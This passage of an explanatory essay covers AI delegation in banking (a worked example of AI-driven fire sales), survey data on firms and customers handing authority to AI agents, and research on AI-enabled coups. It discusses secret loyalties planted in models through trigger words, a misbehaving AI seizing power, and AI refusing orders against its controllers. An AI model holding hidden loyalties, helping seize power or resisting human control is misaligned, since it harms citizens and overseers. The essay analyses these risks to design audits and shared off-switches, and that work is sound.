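Danielsson and Uthemann go too far if they mean that penalties no longer work at all. Fines can't deter an algorithm, but they matter a great deal to the bank that decides whether to use it and how much money it may risk. Knight Capital's directors could have installed a limit that would have saved the company without understanding every line of its software. Penalties can still make a bank set such limits, though they work less well when the right limit is hard to find, or when a bank that obeys it loses business to one that doesn't.

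Competition is central to their argument. They write that supervisors can do little or nothing to slow the move to autonomous AI, because any bank that adopts it gains an immediate advantage and its rivals must follow. Supervisors can legally forbid a particular use, but a supervisor that acted alone might send the business to banks in other countries, much as a bank that kept strict human oversight might lose customers to rivals at home.

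### The cost of selling last

In a financial crisis, a bank stops trying to make money and tries to survive. Danielsson writes in *How authorities should tackle AI challenges* that the first bank to act decisively is the most likely to survive, while those that act late face huge losses or bankruptcy.

Suppose four banks have each borrowed to buy 10 million of the same company's bonds, which trade at £100. At 10am a false rumour spreads that the company is in trouble. Each bank that sells all its bonds lowers the price by about £5. If the price falls below £90, the banks' lenders will demand cash, so no bank can safely wait for the rumour to be disproved.

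| Order of sale | Average price received | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| First | £97 | £30 million |
| Second | £92 | £80 million |
| Third | £87 | £130 million |
| Fourth | £82 | £180 million |

If all four banks had kept their bonds, the price would have slipped to £99 until the company denied the rumour, and each bank would have been down only £10 million. A bank should therefore hold if it trusts the others to hold, but sell before them if it expects them to sell.

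Three of the banks let AI trade without human approval. When one system sells, the other two treat the falling price as confirmation of the rumour, and all three have finished selling within a minute. The fourth bank requires a committee to approve any sale this large. The committee needs 20 minutes to meet, and the bank loses £150 million more than the first bank to sell. The committee may have been right to doubt the rumour, but the bank's lenders force it to sell anyway.

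The board will probably abolish the committee at its next meeting. The directors can keep the written policy that people are in charge, but decide in advance that the AI may sell without approval in an emergency. The fourth bank would then behave like the other three, even though no law had changed and nobody had disobeyed an order.

A circuit breaker would work much better, because it would bind every bank at once. Suppose it stops trading in the bond for an hour after a 5% fall. The first bank sells, the price reaches £95, and the other three have time to find out that the rumour is false. The fourth bank loses nothing by waiting for its committee, because its rivals have to wait too. Banks might still rush to sell before the halt begins, as Chinese investors seem to have done in 2016, and most bonds trade through dealers instead of a single exchange that could enforce the halt. But the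 example suggests that human authority is most likely to survive competition when rules make everyone wait.

Danielsson and Uthemann propose a different solution, an automatic facility that lends to banks as soon as a shock hits. In the example, the central bank would lend against the bonds at once, so no bank would have to sell them to repay its own lenders. Each bank's AI could then predict that the others would hold their bonds. Officials would still decide who could borrow and on what terms, but before the crisis instead of during it. The danger is that banks' AI systems would learn the terms and take larger risks because the loans were assured.

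Their other remedies would help supervisors keep up. Supervisors should build AI into their main work instead of leaving it to the IT department, and prefer suppliers in their own country, which they have some control over. They could connect their AI directly to the banks' systems and ask how those systems would respond to events such as a sudden fall in house prices. They should also record which parts of each bank use AI and who supplies it, because banks that use the same supplier's AI may all sell assets at the same moment.

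Danielsson and Uthemann suggest federated learning for supervisory authorities that can't legally share data. Each authority trains a model on its own records and shares only the model's parameters, which the authorities combine into a joint model. Danielsson and Uthemann say nobody could practically reconstruct the records from those parameters. That claim is too strong, since researchers have recovered training data from shared models in some settings, but authorities can add further protection.

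Supervisors may not see the need for any of this while markets are calm. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to smooth out small daily market movements and make the rare large ones worse. After five calm years, a supervisor might conclude that the banks had their systems under control.

### How much firms have handed over

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) gives the broadest picture of how far delegation has gone. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the centre surveyed 352 financial firms, 146 companies that sell AI to them, and 130 regulators. Of the financial firms, 203 were fintechs (young companies that offer financial services through technology) and 149 were traditional institutions such as banks and insurers.

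The researchers found that 52% of the firms were adopting AI agents, but only 23% had moved beyond a pilot. Even an agent in wider use may need a person's approval before it acts, so neither figure measures how much authority the agents have.

Regulators are well behind, with 28% adopting agents even by the same generous definition. This fits Danielsson's description of an arms race that the authorities are losing. Many regulators also rely on the same supplier as the firms they oversee, since 76% of firms and 48% of regulators used OpenAI's models.

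Firms are adopting AI despite concerns about its safety. In the same survey, 55% of them named the loss of human oversight as a leading risk. Kulveit and colleagues would predict this result if competition were pushing firms to act against their own judgement, but we would also expect it if firms saw the risk and thought the benefits were worth it. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

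Regulators, financial firms and AI suppliers disagree about who should answer for mistakes made by AI. Among regulators, 38% would hold the financial firm mainly responsible, compared with 18% of firms and 16% of suppliers. Firms and suppliers most often prefer to decide case by case. A firm has less reason to keep close control of an agent if it expects to argue afterwards about who was at fault for the agent's mistakes.

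All these figures come from organisations that volunteered and reported on themselves. The researchers warn that firms with a strong interest in AI may have been more likely to reply, and more than a third of the firms had about 50 employees or fewer. The law firm Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* quotes the survey's forecast, made by the same self-selected group, that autonomous agents will be mainstream in finance within five years.

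### What customers say they would hand over

Mills found that one in five British adults is open to letting AI make financial decisions for them. The figure comes from an April 2026 online survey of 5,026 people with bank accounts, with details in the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*.

Each person read about three versions of one of five services, such as moving money between accounts or managing insurance. In the first version, the AI only made suggestions. In the second, it acted with permission each time, and in the third, it acted alone on instructions the customer had given in advance. After each version, people said how likely they would be to use "something like this, if it were available to you now". The share who would definitely or probably use it fell from 36% for the first version to 30% for the second and 20% for the third. For the third version, 4% would definitely use it and 41%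 definitely would not.

The wording makes the last version sound fairly safe. For bank accounts, it began, "You can choose to let the AI move money on its own", and explained that the customer would set the rules and be told about every action. This gives the AI less power than "making decisions" suggests. Even so, only 16% of those who read about this service would use it, compared with 24% for insurance.

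People in the same survey were more cautious when asked whether they would give an AI "real time access to your banking and financial data". Just 13% said yes, and 70% said no. An AI that moves money to prevent an overdraft would need that access, so some of the people who liked the service had probably not thought about what it required.

People's behaviour is even more cautious. Of the 769 who already used AI for tasks such as budgeting, 14% (about 108 people, or 2% of the whole sample) gave it continuing access to their data, accounts or software. That access doesn't necessarily let the AI spend their money. Of those who used AI when choosing a financial product, 62% to 80%, depending on the product, compared its advice with other sources.

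Stated willingness could also underestimate how many people will use agents in future. People answered as individuals choosing freely in 2026. If a neighbour's agent earned her an extra £300 a year, or the best savings rates went only to customers with agents, some of the 68% who refused might change their minds without trusting AI any more. The survey also can't show whether customers would read the notices, spot a bad decision, or remember how to manage without the agent. In the survey, 57% were seriously worried that AI could leave them unable to make financial decisions unaided.

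Many small delegations can add up to an outcome that nobody chose. Mills warns that if enough customers used agents, money might move continuously between banks. Suppose a bank has £10 billion in deposits and keeps £1.5 billion ready to pay out. If customers with a fifth of the deposits let agents manage them, and the agents all react to the same bad news, they could ask for £2 billion within minutes. Each customer would still have full authority over her own account, but none could stop the bank run.

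### Whose orders the AI follows

Even if AI stays perfectly obedient, people in general may lose power to the few it obeys. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They have in mind future systems that outperform the best people in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking.

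*AI-enabled coups* starts from a point close to Kulveit's. It notes that even dictators now rely on other people, including soldiers who may refuse an order. A general with an army of AI systems would need only the obedience of those systems.

Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make a coup easier. The designers of a military or government AI could make it loyal to the person in charge instead of to the law. Someone could give a system a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve the public until the coup began. Or a few people could have sole use of the most capable systems, perhaps because they ran the company that built them.

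In a 2025 interview by Wiblin, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, Davidson described three forms a seizure of power might take. Plotters could turn an existing army against the government, or a private group could build an armed force of its own. In the third form, which would be the hardest to recognise, an elected leader could use AI to gradually weaken the courts, parliament and the press while giving only orders within his formal powers.

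No one has staged a coup using AI in place of human supporters, so the argument rests on reasoning about what people with power would do. That reasoning is more familiar than most in this field, because ambitious leaders have overthrown governments many times. It is uncertain whether AI could replace enough of the people those leaders needed. If a leader's robots still depended on human mechanics, for example, the mechanics could strike.

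### Dividing the power to command

The safeguards mostly try to recreate a risk that plotters now face, that the people they need will refuse to help. Davidson and colleagues want developers to write and enforce rules against misuse, inspect their systems for secret loyalties, and share access to their best models with several groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, watch frontier developers more closely, and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. An army whose drones, communications and intelligence systems came from three companies would be harder to take over through one corrupt supplier.

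A law-following AI would refuse an open order to attack parliament, but legal limits on commands offer less protection against a leader who changes the law first.

Audits face a harder technical problem. Suppose a programmer has trained a model to obey him whenever he types four secret words, which he chose at random from a list of 2,000. An auditor who tried 1,000 combinations a second would need about 500 years to test all 16 trillion. She would do better to examine the model's training data, check who was able to change it, and interview the staff. To do that, she needs access that the company's chief executive can't withdraw.

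Each of these safeguards can make another danger worse. An AI that always obeys its commander is easier to correct if its goals are wrong, but it will also help him stage a coup. The coup is harder if the AI refuses illegal orders, but then it must sometimes act on its own judgement against the people in charge of it. If that judgement is faulty, the refusal looks much like the resistance to human control that safety researchers fear. Sharing a powerful model among many groups stops one of them from dominating the rest, but it also gives thieves more places to steal the model from and leaves more copies to switch off in an emergency.

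The same conflict affects the off-switch. Imagine that five officials can each stop a country's most important AI systems. Each has a 90% chance of being reachable in time in an emergency and a 5% chance of being willing to misuse the power, for instance by switching off the opposition's systems on election day.

| Officials who must agree | Chance that enough are reachable | Chance that enough would misuse it |
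|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | more than 99.9% | 23% |
| Three of the five | 99% | 0.1% |
| All five | 59% | almost none |

Requiring three officials gives up very little speed and removes nearly all of the risk of abuse. These figures hold only if the officials are independent, which they won't be if the president appointed all five or if they all use the same telephone network. The number required can also vary by command, so that two officials might be enough to pause a system, while an order to use force might need four. A lower threshold for pausing makes sense when a pause does little harm, but pausing a country's air defences could expose it to attack.

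Guarding against one of these dangers can also guard against the other. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* on the web forum LessWrong argues that anyone who attempted a coup with AI would make it very easy for a badly behaved AI to take power. The plotter would have to give the system enormous power, and could hardly have a large staff check on it while keeping the plot secret. If so, measures that prevent secret use of powerful systems protect people from both ambitious leaders and unreliable machines. These measures include outside audits, records that no one person can erase, and a rule that several people must approve the largest commands. They are therefore better places to start than choosing between total obedience and independent judgement for AI.

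### Signs that authority is eroding

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence directly. In the economy, researchers could track the share of national income that goes to workers, the share of large corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. In the state, they could track the complexity of new laws and the use of AI in courts, policymaking and the security services.

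Workers in the United States have received about 60% of national income for more than a century, so by that measure the erosion Kulveit and colleagues fear had not begun when they wrote. But this is a late signal, because if wages rise before they collapse, the workers' share may stay high for years while companies lose the ability to operate without AI.

Stopping an AI system will probably become harder before the formal rules about who can stop it change. A bank could measure this by switching off its main AI system for one day each quarter and recording how much of the normal work its staff completed. If the figure fell from 80% to 50% and then to 20% over three years, managers would be losing the power to stop the system even though the bank's policy hadn't changed. The bank should also record each time someone recommended a stop, what the managers decided, and why. It is more worrying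 if managers refuse because the bank can't do without the system than if they refuse because they checked it and found no fault.

Supervisors could combine these results across banks and add the supplier data that Danielsson and Uthemann want. If thirty of forty banks relied on the same company's model and could do less than a fifth of their work without it, neither the banks nor the supervisor could realistically order a halt.

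None of these measures would reveal a concentration of power. To detect one, auditors could work out the smallest number of people who could together give a critical AI system an order that nobody else could see or block. For a human army, that number runs into the thousands because so many soldiers have to cooperate. If it fell to three for an automated army, citizens would have reason for alarm even if all three people were honest, because their successors might not be and nobody else could stop them.
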